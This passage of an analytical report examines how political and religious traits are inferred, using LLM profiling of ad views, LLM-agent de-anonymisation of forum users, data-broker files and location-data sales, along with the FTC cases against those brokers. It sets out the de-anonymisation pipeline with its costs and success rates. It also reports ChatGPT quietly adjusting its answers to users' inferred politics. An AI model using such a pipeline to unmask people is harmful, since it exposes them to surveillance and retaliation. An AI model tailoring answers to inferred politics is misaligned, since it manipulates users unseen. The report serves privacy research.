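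A person's party preference can also show in material they neither wrote nor chose, such as the advertisements they see on Facebook. Facebook's systems decide who sees which advertisements partly by predicting who will respond, and the audiences differ by age, sex and politics even when the advertiser did not ask for that. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the options that let advertisers target political beliefs directly. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested whether the advertisements still reveal the viewer's traits. They used 435,314 ad sightings by 891 Australians who had installed a browser plug-in for a research project between 2021 and 2023 and filled in a questionnaire. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, described each advertisement, guessed the viewer's traits from each browsing session, and combined its notes on each person's sessions into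 a final profile.

The final profile gave the right party for 41.6% of people, from five options, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is a real but weak signal, and random guessing may not be the right baseline. Chen and colleagues also tried always guessing the most popular party nationally, which was right for only 3% of the volunteers, so the sample was very unlike Australia. A fairer baseline would be to always guess the most popular party among the volunteers, but they do not report that result. The F1 score of 0.26, far below the accuracy, suggests that the model did well on the larger parties and badly on the rest.

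Six people also judged 100 of the sessions and got the party right 25% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 32% of the time at about 1/223 of the cost. The more advanced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and 31% on the same sessions, although both were far better than the older models at guessing sex. Newer models evidently don't help much when the data contain little political information. A few minutes of Facebook advertisements contain much less about a person's politics than 100 comments do, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would do on Lee and colleagues' data.

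A model given only demographic facts can predict how a group votes while being unreliable on individuals. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, gave four OpenAI models short descriptions of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, with details such as age, district, income bracket and interest in politics, and asked for the probability of each vote in the 2021 election. The combined estimates came close to the official result. The researchers do not assume that the individual predictions are accurate, and rely on the errors cancelling out. The models' training data also runs past 2021, so it may have included the result. A broker's consumer file contains much the same kind of facts, so a seller who showed that its labels add up to the right vote shares would have shown very little about whether any one label is accurate.

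Chatbots can make such guesses without being asked. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts for two invented users, giving one Republican and the other Democratic views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the Democrat. The test was small, with three accounts, and the inference was easy because the users stated their political views openly. But the result means that a chat history can carry political information into conversations about other things.

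### From a pseudonym to a name

Many of the most revealing posts are written under pseudonyms, so a guess about their author is less useful to someone who wants a name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can identify such authors. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their LinkedIn pages, and had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It gave no answer for nearly all the rest.

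These people were easy to identify, the researchers say, because people who link their real names probably also post more about themselves. The researchers ran a less artificial test on Anthropic's published interviews with 125 scientists, which the company had partly redacted. Among the 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent named nine correctly and two incorrectly, according to the researchers' own checks. It refused or gave no name for the other 22.

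In a larger test, the researchers had a model summarise what each account reveals about its owner. A search program then found the most similar profiles, and stronger models picked the most likely match and rated their confidence in it. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, this process found the right account for 45.1% of people when the cut-off was set so that 99% of matches were correct. An older method found 0.1%. Two researchers had devised that method to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and it compares structured lists rather than free text such as forum comments.

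The more a person has posted, the easier it is to link their accounts. In another test, the researchers divided people's Reddit comments about films into two halves, as if two accounts had written them, then tried to match the halves using film opinions alone. With 90% of matches correct, they linked 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

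Most of these tests guarantee that a match exists, but a real investigator often doesn't know whether the person is in the database. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method would find 9% of the matches and 90% of its answers would be right. They present this as a conjecture, and the estimate is fragile. To be 90% right under those conditions, the method can make only one false match per million accounts that have none. The researchers tried 5,000 such accounts, so the estimate requires that none of them produced a false match. A single one would have lowered the share of correct answers to about 4%. Models also do worse on some material. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court rulings.

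### Starting from a belief

A language model needs no labelled examples, so an operator can describe almost any belief, such as opposition to a particular war, and use the model to look for it in posts collected for another purpose. Investigations usually start with a suspect, but an operator who can also re-identify the people who wrote the posts can start with an opinion and get a list of names.

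No experiment described here ran that whole sequence, and errors at each stage carry over into the next. For a large party, the list could still be fairly accurate. If the model correctly classifies 80% of the people it flags and 90% of the names are correct, about 72% of the entries on the list would be correct.

Such a model would do poorly at finding people who hold a rare opinion, because most of the accounts it flagged would be false positives. If 1% of 100,000 accounts hold the opinion, a model that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others is right about only 3.9% of the 20,600 accounts it flags. Trying to identify the people behind all the flagged accounts, at $1 to $4 each, would cost between $20,600 and $82,400. An operator who did not first narrow the list to the model's most confident guesses would receive thousands of plausible names, with no sign that nearly all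 of them had been wrongly flagged.

Staab and colleagues found that neither anonymising the text nor the models' own safety training did much to prevent inference. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block re-identification either, because its steps, summarising, searching and ranking, are also common, harmless uses of the models. They suggest that platforms restrict automated collection and bulk exports of posts. This would slow new collection but would not affect posts that data brokers have already copied.

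## Acxiom's consumer files and how accurate purchased profiles are

Data brokers sell ready-made guesses about people's politics and religion, so a buyer does not have to run a model on their posts. Until recently, few people outside the trade could see these guesses. New laws in several states now let residents demand their own files, and some, including those of Oregon and Minnesota, also make the broker name the companies that bought them. The American consumer group Consumer Reports asked volunteers to use these rights, and on 16 September 2026 the news outlets The Markup and CalMatters published what Acxiom had sent back.

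Tracey Reed, a non-profit worker in Oregon, received a 58-page file covering her income, jobs, education, online shopping and donations. It gave a latitude and longitude for her home and listed dozens of companies that had bought data or inferences about her. She said much of it was wrong. Other volunteers received similar files, in which Acxiom scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to spend money at Nike or own a particular model of car. It also estimated their body mass and drinking, whether they had trouble affording food, and whether they had shown interest in the Army online. The files named more than 100 buyers, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi and JPMorgan Chase, and General Motors. Consumer Reports itself uses information derived from Acxiom and other brokers, partly to judge who is likely to become a member.

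Acxiom says it can deduce political leanings, and it has held political data for years. In 2013 it opened a website where people could see some of their own data, and *Online data brokers know you surprisingly well* (2013) lists political party among the fields, along with birth date and marital status. The company claims to have profiles of about 95% of American adults, according to Lecher. The files of volunteers who requested their data show what Acxiom sells, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because these volunteers are unlikely to be typical.

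### How a broker makes a score

A broker first has to decide which records belong to the same person. A loyalty card may list an email address, a car registration may list a name and street, and a magazine subscription may spell the name differently. Acxiom matches records with a system called AbiliTec, which links each one to the same consumer's records in other databases and on other devices, according to *Guarding Digital Privacy* (2025). Two people at one address are easy to confuse, and a mistake puts one person's purchases into the other's profile.

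The broker then trains a model on people whose traits it already knows and uses it to score everyone else. Where no voter roll lists people's party, the known traits may come from a survey or a list of customers or donors. *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center audit, describes vendors that combine voter rolls, consumer data and surveys. Vendors also use sources such as magazine subscriptions to guess who owns a gun or enjoys boating, and they sell those guesses.

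Vendors can get a person's race from voter records in some states, mostly in the South. Elsewhere they guess it from surnames and the racial makeup of the neighbourhood.

A vendor's score of 70 may not mean a 70% chance. Pew could check this for voting because four vendors had scored its survey panel on the chance of voting in the 2016 election. In one vendor's file, the lowest-scoring quarter of people had an average score of 27, but 68% of them voted. In another's, the lowest quarter averaged 51, and 47% voted. Pew's panellists are more interested in politics than most people, which may explain part of the first vendor's error, but the second vendor scored largely the same people, and its scores for the lowest quarter were much closer to actual turnout.

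To turn the scores into an audience segment, the broker chooses a cut-off, and a lower cut-off gives it more names to sell. Online advertising also requires linking the names to browsers and phones, a step known as onboarding. LiveRamp, once part of Acxiom, specialises in this.

### Party and religion in commercial voter files

Pew's audit is one of the few that have tested labels for beliefs. Igielnik and colleagues gave five vendors the details of 3,985 members of Pew's survey panel, including names, addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and email addresses. Each vendor returned the data it held on the people it could find. The researchers then compared the labels with the panellists' own survey answers.

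Each vendor found between 50% and 79% of the panel. They did worst with people who move often or take little part in politics. The share of people found by all five vendors was 59% among those aged 65 and over, but only 22% among those under 30 and 14% among those who had moved in the past year.

When a vendor found a person, its party label was right 67% of the time on average, ranging from 59% for the worst file to 76% for the best. Only 3% of panellists matched to the worst file leaned towards neither party, so a coin toss between the two parties would have been right about half the time. That vendor had classified 20% of them as independent, which accounts for some of its errors. All the files recognised Democrats more often than Republicans. The best one identified 85% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, partly because most black Americans are Democrats, so a vendor that can guess their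 race can usually infer their party.

These figures leave out people the vendor could not find. The best file covered 79% of the panel and had the correct party for 76% of those people, so a buyer who sent in 100 names would have received the correct party for at most about 60 of them. The figures also mix recorded and inferred data, since in about half the country the vendor can copy the party from the voter roll.

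Religion was much harder to infer. The five files gave the right religion for 52% of the panellists who had one. About 60% of those panellists were Protestants, so a vendor that labelled everyone Protestant would have been right for about 60% of them. The best file was right for 61%. Two vendors left religion blank for many people, and both were right about 64% of the time among those they did label.

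The files still contained some information about small faiths. Vendors correctly labelled 33% to 55% of Muslims and 21% to 60% of Jews, although the panel had only 27 Muslims. But these figures don't measure what share of the people labelled Muslim were Muslim. Muslims are such a small group that if a vendor mislabelled one in every 100 other people as Muslim, the wrong labels would outnumber the right ones.

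The vendors also did not try to identify people without a religion, who were nearly a quarter of American adults. A blank entry did not reliably identify them either, since in one file only 28% of the people without a religious label said they were atheist, agnostic or nothing in particular.

### Age, sex and interests in advertising segments

Most audits of advertising data test facts such as age and sex, which should be easier for a broker to get right than political beliefs. In one of three tests reported in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) asked each of six advertising platforms in 2016 to show a charity's advertisement 100,000 times to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the views went to such men, compared with about 26.5% if the platforms had picked internet users at random. The best platform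 reached 72% and the worst 40%.

The platforms could choose websites as well as data, so this test does not isolate the brokers' contribution. For the other two tests, the researchers compared the labels that brokers had attached to survey panelists' browsers with the panelists' own answers.

| Segment | Share who really had the trait (average across brokers) | Share expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|
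| Men | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Men aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | about 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | about 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

Shared devices partly explain why the segments did worse than chance at guessing sex, since the segments were right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. The benchmark may explain some of the rest. Neumann and colleagues assumed that half the people were men, but if their survey panel was mostly women, 42% accuracy would be no worse than guessing. Their test of men aged 25 to 54 was also hard on the brokers, because in most cases it could check only ages 25 to 44 but kept the benchmark for the wider group.

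The interest segments look much more accurate, partly because the traits are so common. Anyone who played, followed or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in sports, so a broker could do well by putting nearly everyone in the segment. But the fitness segments were well above their benchmark, which suggests that browsing records contain more information about what people read than about who they are.

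*Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) used Facebook advertisements to find out which labels data brokers had attached to people. Until October 2018, Facebook let advertisers select users by data from Acxiom, Experian and other brokers. The researchers asked volunteers to Like a Facebook page, then ran a separate advertisement for each of 507 broker labels, aimed only at volunteers with that label. Each advertisement contained a code for its label, such as "We have 8 and 52 ideas" for label 852. A browser extension recorded which advertisements each volunteer saw, and 183 people then rated the accuracy of 1,432 labels.

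Participants rated 40.5% of the data brokers' labels "not at all accurate" and almost the same share "completely accurate". The "not at all accurate" share was 27.4% for Acxiom's labels, based on only 95 ratings, and 25.3% for the labels Facebook derived from what users did on its site. An unemployed student was labeled a top executive, and several people who did not drink were labeled likely buyers of alcohol.

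The brokers' labels about purchases were the most reliable, with 26% entirely wrong, compared with 61% of labels about cars. Consumer Watchdog's *Data Stalkers September Report* (2024) describes an Experian file with about 400 predictions about cars alone, so a long file is not necessarily an accurate one. Venkatadri and colleagues give no separate results for labels about politics or religion, which volunteers could have judged better than anyone else.

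### What purchases and television reveal about ideology

Purchase data can carry political information. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) estimated roughly how much when the data are nearly complete, using a large yearly survey that asked Americans about thousands of products and brands, including mustard. They trained a combination of three standard models on 70% of a sample with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, then used it to predict the ideology of the rest.

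Using purchases alone, the model correctly classified people as liberal or conservative a little over 70% of the time in every year from 1994 to 2009. Using television viewing in 2009, it was 71% accurate, but only 57% accurate using that year's most predictive programme alone, Fox News's *The O'Reilly Factor*. The most predictive brands were mostly food. Conservatives ate more Jell-O and Cool Whip and went more often to Arby's, a sandwich chain, while liberals went more often to Starbucks. Conservatives also fished more, and liberals drank more alcohol.

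Bertrand and Kamenica's result is slightly weaker than that of the Facebook Likes model, which was right about 77% of the time on the same kind of test. Like the face and Reddit studies, it also leaves out people who take neither side. Brokers rarely have data this good. The survey had between 7,241 and 9,368 answers about each person's purchases, whereas a shop's loyalty scheme records only what people buy there. Acxiom's privacy notice says it supplies retail purchases to other companies by category, such as "clothing" or "electronics". Categories that wide would lose most of the detail that distinguishes a household that buys Jell-O from one that buys Starbucks. Purchases could add something to a profile that already has age, race and address, but Bertrand and Kamenica did not test how much.

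### Why sold profiles do worse than laboratory models

Laboratory researchers know that each person's records and survey answers belong together, but a broker has to work out whose records it has. Recent evidence suggests that brokers often match the wrong person when devices are involved. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) tested a vendor that links voter records to devices for political advertising. For 119 devices that also appeared in the researchers' survey archive, it compared the age and sex the user had reported with those in the linked voter record.

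Age and sex both matched in only 21.8% of the links. In the 57% of links where the state differed, both matched 7.4% of the time. Two adults picked at random would match on both roughly one time in eight, so those links look worthless. Where the states matched, age and sex both matched in 41% of links. The sample is small and covers one vendor, and people sometimes give false ages in surveys, but false answers can hardly explain a result this close to chance.

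Errors like these matter more than the quality of the model. Suppose a voter file has the right party for 75% of people, the two parties are equally common, and 40% of devices are linked to the right person. The other 60% of devices get a stranger's party label, which is right half the time. Device labels are then right only 60% of the time, even though the file is as good as the best one Pew tested.

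Matching records to the wrong person is probably not the main source of errors in every market. Facebook matched its users to brokers' files by phone number and email address, which is more reliable than matching browsers. In the 2019 audit, the median volunteer still had about 40% of their labels wrong, and more than nine in ten of those with any broker labels had at least one wrong. If most of the remaining errors had come from mistaken identity, some volunteers would have had almost entirely wrong labels and others almost none.

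Outdated records explain some of the inaccuracy. The volunteers said that about 24% of the labels they had not rated completely accurate had probably been more accurate in the past, while the rest probably had not. Two of them, for example, had once bought children's food but no longer did. Models also become outdated. Bertrand and Kamenica found that the shows most indicative of ideology in 2001 included *Will & Grace* and college football, but by 2009 the top three were all Fox News programmes.

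The examples a broker uses to train its models can also be unreliable. Neumann and colleagues describe brokers inferring that someone is a woman from visits to beauty websites, a rule that requires no confirmed data on anyone's sex. If the training labels are guesses like this, a better model will learn to reproduce the guesses. Acxiom states in its privacy notice that it may use its data to train and calibrate AI models, but this will not help much if the labels are wrong.

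Recent studies have found the same kinds of faults in other brokers' records. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher requested personal data under California law. Four brokers sent vague inferences, with several age ranges or contradictory interests, and two had wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers studied companies that sell people's online enquiries to businesses. They submitted test profiles and bought them back. One seller's records included a height and weight that its form had never requested. These were either placeholders or data from another broker, and a buyer could not tell which.

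Sellers also lose little by being wrong. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at an advertising company who now works for an industry watchdog, told The Record for its article *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers* that she had seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor. Each extra segment gives the broker another chance to sell that person's data. Scott McKinley, whose company Truthset sells checks on data quality, said that brokers pursue size and that advertisers cannot check what they buy. He profits from the problem he describes, but the audits are consistent with his account. The law adds little pressure. A 2013 staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee said that marketing data had far fewer legal protections on accuracy than American credit reports.

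Neumann told The Record that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier. Companies that deal with people directly tend to have better data. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann and Tucker found that ads targeted with such data reached managers who buy computer systems more reliably than ads targeted with brokers' segments or at random.

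### When a poor guess is good enough

Jordan Abbott, Acxiom's chief privacy officer, told The Record that the company's inferences are "informed guesses", and that wrong ones matter more in health and financial decisions than in advertising. That is a reasonable defence for advertising, because an advertiser can be wrong about individuals as long as the extra people it reaches are worth more than the data costs.

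If a segment contains 30% more of the right people than a random audience does, the advertiser can pay up to 30% on top of the price of the advertisement and still break even. A party label that is right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random picks, gives a gain of 34%. That label is worth up to 20 cents for a campaign leaflet that costs 60 cents to print and post, and up to 68 cents per thousand views for an online advertisement that costs $2 per thousand. Neumann and colleagues concluded that brokers' segments were often not worth their price unless the advertising itself was expensive.

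The defence fails when the buyer acts on a single person, because that buyer cannot average out the errors. Justin Sherman, an expert on data brokers, told The Record that insurers regularly buy personal data to help set prices, so a wrong inference could raise someone's premium. The data may have been collected for another purpose. In a case that Gueorguieva and colleagues describe, General Motors sold its customers' driving records without their consent to two brokers, which turned them into risk scores for car insurers. Those records were factual, but inferred data could reach insurers the same way, and customers would see only the premium, not the inference behind it.

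People also can't easily correct a label they don't know about. Garcia asked a large broker for her own file, which listed her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two. She is married, has no children and has no Asian ancestry. Anyone using the broker's data to study or find Southeast Asians would have wrongly included her.

Errors in consumer files are little comfort to the people whose files are correct. A vendor that recognises 85% of Democrats is right about most of them, however often it mislabels other people. The Record mentions a cremation company that advertised to a Connecticut resident who had just finished chemotherapy, and such an advertisement hurts most when the guess about the person's health is correct.

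Each campaign would waste one advertisement on the person Garcia found in both parties' donor segments. An employer or investigator who bought only the Republican list would see that person's name and party, with no sign that the same seller might also have listed them under the other party.

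## Gravy Analytics, Mobilewalla and the sale of location data

The party label in a consumer file may be a guess based on other guesses, but a location point starts as a record that a phone with a particular advertising ID reported particular coordinates at a particular time. Someone then infers why the phone's owner was there. Location brokers sell both the points and the inferences. Much of what outsiders know about the trade comes from cases the FTC has brought since 2022 against Kochava, X-Mode, Gravy Analytics, Mobilewalla and a few others.

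### From the phone to the broker

Brokers get location points from code inside apps and from advertising auctions. App makers usually add ready-made packages, called software development kits (SDKs), for jobs such as drawing a map or showing an advertisement. X-Mode, a broker that later became Outlogic, paid app makers to include its SDK. Once a user gives such an app access to the phone's location, perhaps for a weather forecast, the SDK can read it too and send it to the broker with the advertising ID.

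Advertising SDKs can leak location without the app maker intending it. Cohen and Budington (2026), in *Developers*, found several that collect and share location by default in any app with permission to use it, as their suppliers publicly acknowledge. Both work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. According to EFF (2026), some of these SDKs automatically feed locations into systems that brokers use to track people.

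Advertising auctions are one such system. When someone opens an app that has space for an advertisement, software in the app sends a description of the phone, known as a bid request, to an exchange. The exchange passes it to many potential advertisers, which bid for the space in a fraction of a second. The bid request contains the phone's advertising ID, the time, the app's name, the make of the phone and, if the user has turned on location sharing, the phone's precise location. Losing bidders also see this data. Exchanges forbid them to keep it for other uses, but the FTC has repeated experts' warnings that few technical controls, if any, prevent this.

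In its *Complaint in the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, the FTC alleged that Mobilewalla, a Georgia broker, had ignored those terms for years. It bid for clients and kept the data from the requests whether it won or lost. It estimated that between January 2018 and June 2020, about 60% of its consumer data came from exchanges. In 2018 it collected 77 million advertising IDs paired with locations, and in 2019 it collected 273 million. These are not counts of Americans, since the company advertised data from more than 40 countries and a person can have several IDs.

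Other brokers are aggregators, which combine location points from many suppliers and resell them. According to the FTC's *Complaint in the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*, the Virginia company collected no data directly from phones. It bought data from suppliers that had sometimes bought it from other suppliers, and it claimed to process 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Gravy sold to businesses, while its subsidiary Venntel sold the same data to government customers, including American immigration agencies.

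Each resale takes the data further from what the phone's owner agreed to. One of Gravy's suppliers showed users a screen headed "Let's get you some cash", which asked for their location to show them nearby shops and offers, without mentioning brokers or governments. Mobilewalla typically checked the privacy notices of three to five apps per supplier, although some suppliers collected data from thousands. When a potential client asked for specific consent from American users, a Mobilewalla employee replied that the deal was "dead".

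### From a place to a belief

An analyst can extend the mosque rule described earlier to everywhere a phone goes, by grouping its points by advertising ID and matching each daytime stop with a map of churches, clinics, union halls and rally sites. Here is an invented trail covering four weeks, with the label that each stop would produce:

| When | Where the phone was | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Most nights | A house on Alder Street | Home address |
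| Three Fridays out of four, 1 p.m. | A mosque | Muslim |
| One Saturday afternoon | The square outside city hall, during a rally | Political activist |
| Two Tuesday evenings | A union hall | Union member |

Every label except the address could be wrong. The phone's owner might clean the mosque, cover rallies for a newspaper, and exercise on Tuesdays at a gym next to the union hall, 15 metres from the phone's recorded location.

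The error rate depends on the rule, as a hypothetical example for the mosque shows. Suppose 160 worshippers attend every Friday, and each phone has a 50% chance of recording a point during prayers, since apps do not report constantly. Another 16 people who are not Muslim work in the building at that hour, and their phones have the same chance. Every Friday, 400 other people use the bus stop outside, and each of their phones has a 10% chance of wrongly recording a point inside the mosque.

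| Group | People | Flagged after one visit | Flagged after three visits in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worshippers | 160 | 150 | 50 |
| Non-Muslim workers | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Bus passengers | 400 | 138 | 1 or 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 50% | 89% |

Requiring repeat visits removes nearly all the bus passengers, because random errors rarely recur. It doesn't remove the cleaner, who visits as regularly as a worshipper, and it misses 110 of the 160 worshippers. It also fails if the errors are not random. For example, a phone that works out its position from nearby Wi-Fi could place the bus stop inside the mosque every week.

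A rally usually happens once, so a broker cannot use repeat visits to identify participants. The phones in the square belong to demonstrators, police officers, reporters, street vendors, counter-protesters and people who live in the flats above. A broker could exclude phones that pass through quickly or stay overnight, but a reporter who stays all afternoon looks just like a demonstrator in the data.

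Brokers' claims about precision make such mistakes seem less likely than they are. Gravy's documentation asked for coordinates with at least five decimal places, which the FTC equated with about one metre, enough to show which room a person is in. But a position reported to five decimal places may still be 20 metres out, particularly indoors, where satellite signals are weak. Mobilewalla claimed that it could target an area with a radius as small as 25 metres. A circle that size covers nearly 2,000 square metres and could include several businesses on a shopping street.

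According to the FTC, the attorney general of Massachusetts took action in 2018 against a company that sent advertisements about abortion and its alternatives to "abortion-minded women". The company had built this segment from phones in or near the waiting rooms of reproductive health clinics, so it would also have included receptionists and patients who were there for other reasons.

The name of an app can sometimes suggest a person's religion or sexuality, wherever the phone was. Bid requests include the app's name, and Mobilewalla passed app names on with its location points, so a point could be linked to a prayer app or a gay dating app.

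### How few points single out a person

A few location points can be enough to single out a person's trail, even in data that brokers often defend as anonymous because it carries an ID instead of a name. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of records for 1.5 million mobile phone customers, with locations recorded only by hour and nearest antenna. Four random points distinguished a person's trail from all others 95% of the time, and two were enough for more than half of the people. Merging neighbouring antennas or longer stretches of time reduced these figures only slowly.

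The result means that someone who already knows four places a person has been, and when, could find that person's trail and read everything else in it, though the four points alone don't supply a name. A colleague could do this from two meetings, a lunch and a flight. Brokers' data is patchier than a phone company's, so the person may not be in it at all. If they are, their trail should be easier to pick out, because positions from satellites are more precise than positions from antennas.

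A buyer who knows nothing about a device's owner can start with the address where the device spends the night. Venntel told potential customers that it had tracked one "VIP Device" for 90 days and found where its user slept and worked, and which other government buildings the user visited. Mobilewalla's chief executive boasted in a 2020 email that the company found home addresses more accurately than its competitors did because it stored data for longer. An address nearly identifies someone who lives alone in a house. It is much less useful for a tower block, or for a rented house where the property record names the landlord.

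Some companies sell tables that link advertising IDs to names, addresses and phone numbers, which lets buyers skip this step. At least one of Gravy's suppliers advertised such a service. The tables may be as unreliable as the links between voter records and devices described earlier, but a buyer who also has the overnight address can check one against the other.

### What the FTC alleged about religion, politics and protest

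Gravy offered more than 1,100 audience segments, including "Political Activist", "Likely Democrat Voter" and "Likely Republican Voter", and claimed to have put at least 250 million advertising IDs into one or more of them. It said the Republican segment was based on attendance at Republican political events and at events and venues "affiliated with conservative topics", so the segment could include a hotel waiter or an opponent who came to heckle. For one customer, Gravy also drew boundaries around particular churches and supplied the IDs of people who attended, along with which church they visited, the date of each visit and how often they went.

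Another Gravy product, called "persona", returned every segment attached to an advertising ID that a customer supplied, rather than a list of people in one segment, such as likely Republicans. A customer could use it to learn dozens of things about one phone, including its owner's probable party.

Mobilewalla built custom audience segments for clients, and the FTC alleged that it placed no restrictions on which characteristics it would use. Clients used these segments to target Hispanic churchgoers and members of the LGBTQ+ community. Mobilewalla also drew boundaries around polling places and state capitols, and often worked out the home addresses of the people inside them. It advertised that it could tell whether someone had attended a political rally in the past five years. It also tried to follow union organisers from a workplace. The FTC described this as an experiment and did not say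 who wanted the information or whether it succeeded.

In the best-known example, Mobilewalla published a profile in June 2020 of people who had protested the death of George Floyd, a black man killed by a Minneapolis police officer. It gave totals by race and gender, and showed how many protesters came from the city where they protested. The company drew boundaries around the protests after they had taken place and searched its stored data for phones that had been inside them. To help determine race, it checked which places of worship those phones had previously been in. An employee explained in an internal email that "African-American churches indicate you are likely black."

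Attending a black church is reasonable evidence of race, since most people who regularly attend one are black. But it can't be used to infer the race of protesters who do not go to church, and a model that guessed their race from other records would introduce the errors described earlier. As with the Czech vote predictions, the totals could be about right even if many individual guesses were wrong. The public saw only the totals, but to calculate them Mobilewalla had to list phones that had been at the protests and assign a race to at least some of them. The FTC separately alleged that Mobilewalla had transferred location data for government purposes, but did not name an agency or connect those transfers to the protests.

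The FTC's case against X-Mode, announced in January 2024, was mainly about raw location data. The agency alleged that X-Mode sold this data without removing visits to sensitive places, including places of worship, and did not tell users that government contractors would receive it. Apps with X-Mode's SDK included a popular Muslim prayer app.

Kochava, an Idaho company that also measures how well mobile advertisements work, faced similar allegations about places of worship. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026), court documents describe its data as including ethnicity and political affiliation. The FTC also alleged that customers could combine Kochava's categories to identify specific groups, such as pregnant Muslim women.

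### What the orders forbid

All four companies settled, and none of them admitted the allegations. The orders agree about places of worship and differ about almost everything else:

| Company | Places of worship | Union offices | Protests | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Mode | No sale | No sale | Must stop buyers linking phones to them | FTC order, final since April 2024 |
| Gravy and Venntel | No use or sale | No use or sale | Must not link phones to them, or let buyers do so | FTC order, final since January 2025 |
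| Mobilewalla | No use or sale | No use or sale | No use or sale | FTC order, final since January 2025 |
| Kochava | No sale | Not listed | Not listed | Court order, June 2026 to June 2036 |

Most of these bans have exceptions, such as for a service the user has asked for and agreed to. The FTC's *Decision and Order in the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc* goes further by forbidding the company to keep anything it learns in an advertising auction except to take part in that auction. The FTC had never before alleged that collecting data this way was unfair.

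Mobilewalla is also barred from selling data that could reveal where someone lives. The FTC's *Decision and Order in the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc* requires Gravy to prevent its customers from working out home addresses, through contracts and by planting marked records in the data to detect resale. These may be the most useful provisions, because the overnight address usually identifies the person behind an ID. Kochava's order has no equivalent provisions.

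The bans leave several gaps. Each company draws up its own list of sensitive places, and the bans cover only the places listed. If a mosque shares a building with a shop, a broker may still record a visit to the mosque as a visit to the shop, and a buyer with a map can see that the mosque is at the same address. Gravy's order covers "demonstrations, marches, and protests" but doesn't mention party fundraisers or campaign dinners, the kind of event behind a segment like "Likely Republican Voter".

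The largest gap concerns government use of the data. The Gravy order does not count data as location data when federal agencies use it for national security, which it defines broadly enough to include "internal security" and counterterrorism. Venntel's business is selling to the public sector, so the exemption could cover much of it. Kochava's order has a similar exemption. Mobilewalla's is much narrower, applying only to data collected outside the United States.

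The commissioners disagreed about how far the FTC should go. MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* reports that Melissa Holyoak voted against the Mobilewalla case because she thought the complaint barely explained how collecting the data had injured anyone. The complaint's clearest example of harm was a Catholic priest who lost his position after a private group used location data to expose him. But the FTC did not allege that Mobilewalla had supplied that data, and it used the same example against Gravy.

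Andrew Ferguson agreed that Mobilewalla's collection of data from auctions was unfair, but not that creating audience segments was unlawful. In a statement the FTC published with the case, he objected that the agency's list of sensitive categories covered political protests but not gun ownership, and called the choice arbitrary or political. The objection has some merit, since a label such as "gun owner" could hurt people in the same way, but it is a better argument for adding gun shops than for leaving out protests. Ferguson became the agency's chairman in January 2025, and the next big location order, Kochava's, omitted protests, union offices and LGBTQ+ venues. His views may explain the difference, though the order includes no explanation.

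### What a judge has decided

No court has found that any of these companies did what the FTC alleged. X-Mode, Gravy and Mobilewalla settled within the agency's own process, in which the commissioners who approve a complaint also approve the settlement. Mobilewalla denied wrongdoing, according to *FTC targets Mobilewalla over use of real-time bidding location data* on the trade site Mobile Marketing Reads, but its order records only that the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. Gravy's order includes the same statement.

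Only the Kochava case went before a judge. The FTC sued in August 2022, and in May 2023 Judge B. Lynn Winmill dismissed the complaint because it did not allege enough harm to consumers, but he let the agency amend it. In February 2024 he refused to dismiss the amended version. At that stage judges assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling supports the FTC's legal theory but does not establish what Kochava did. Kochava responded that the suit rested on hypothetical privacy violations, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent*.

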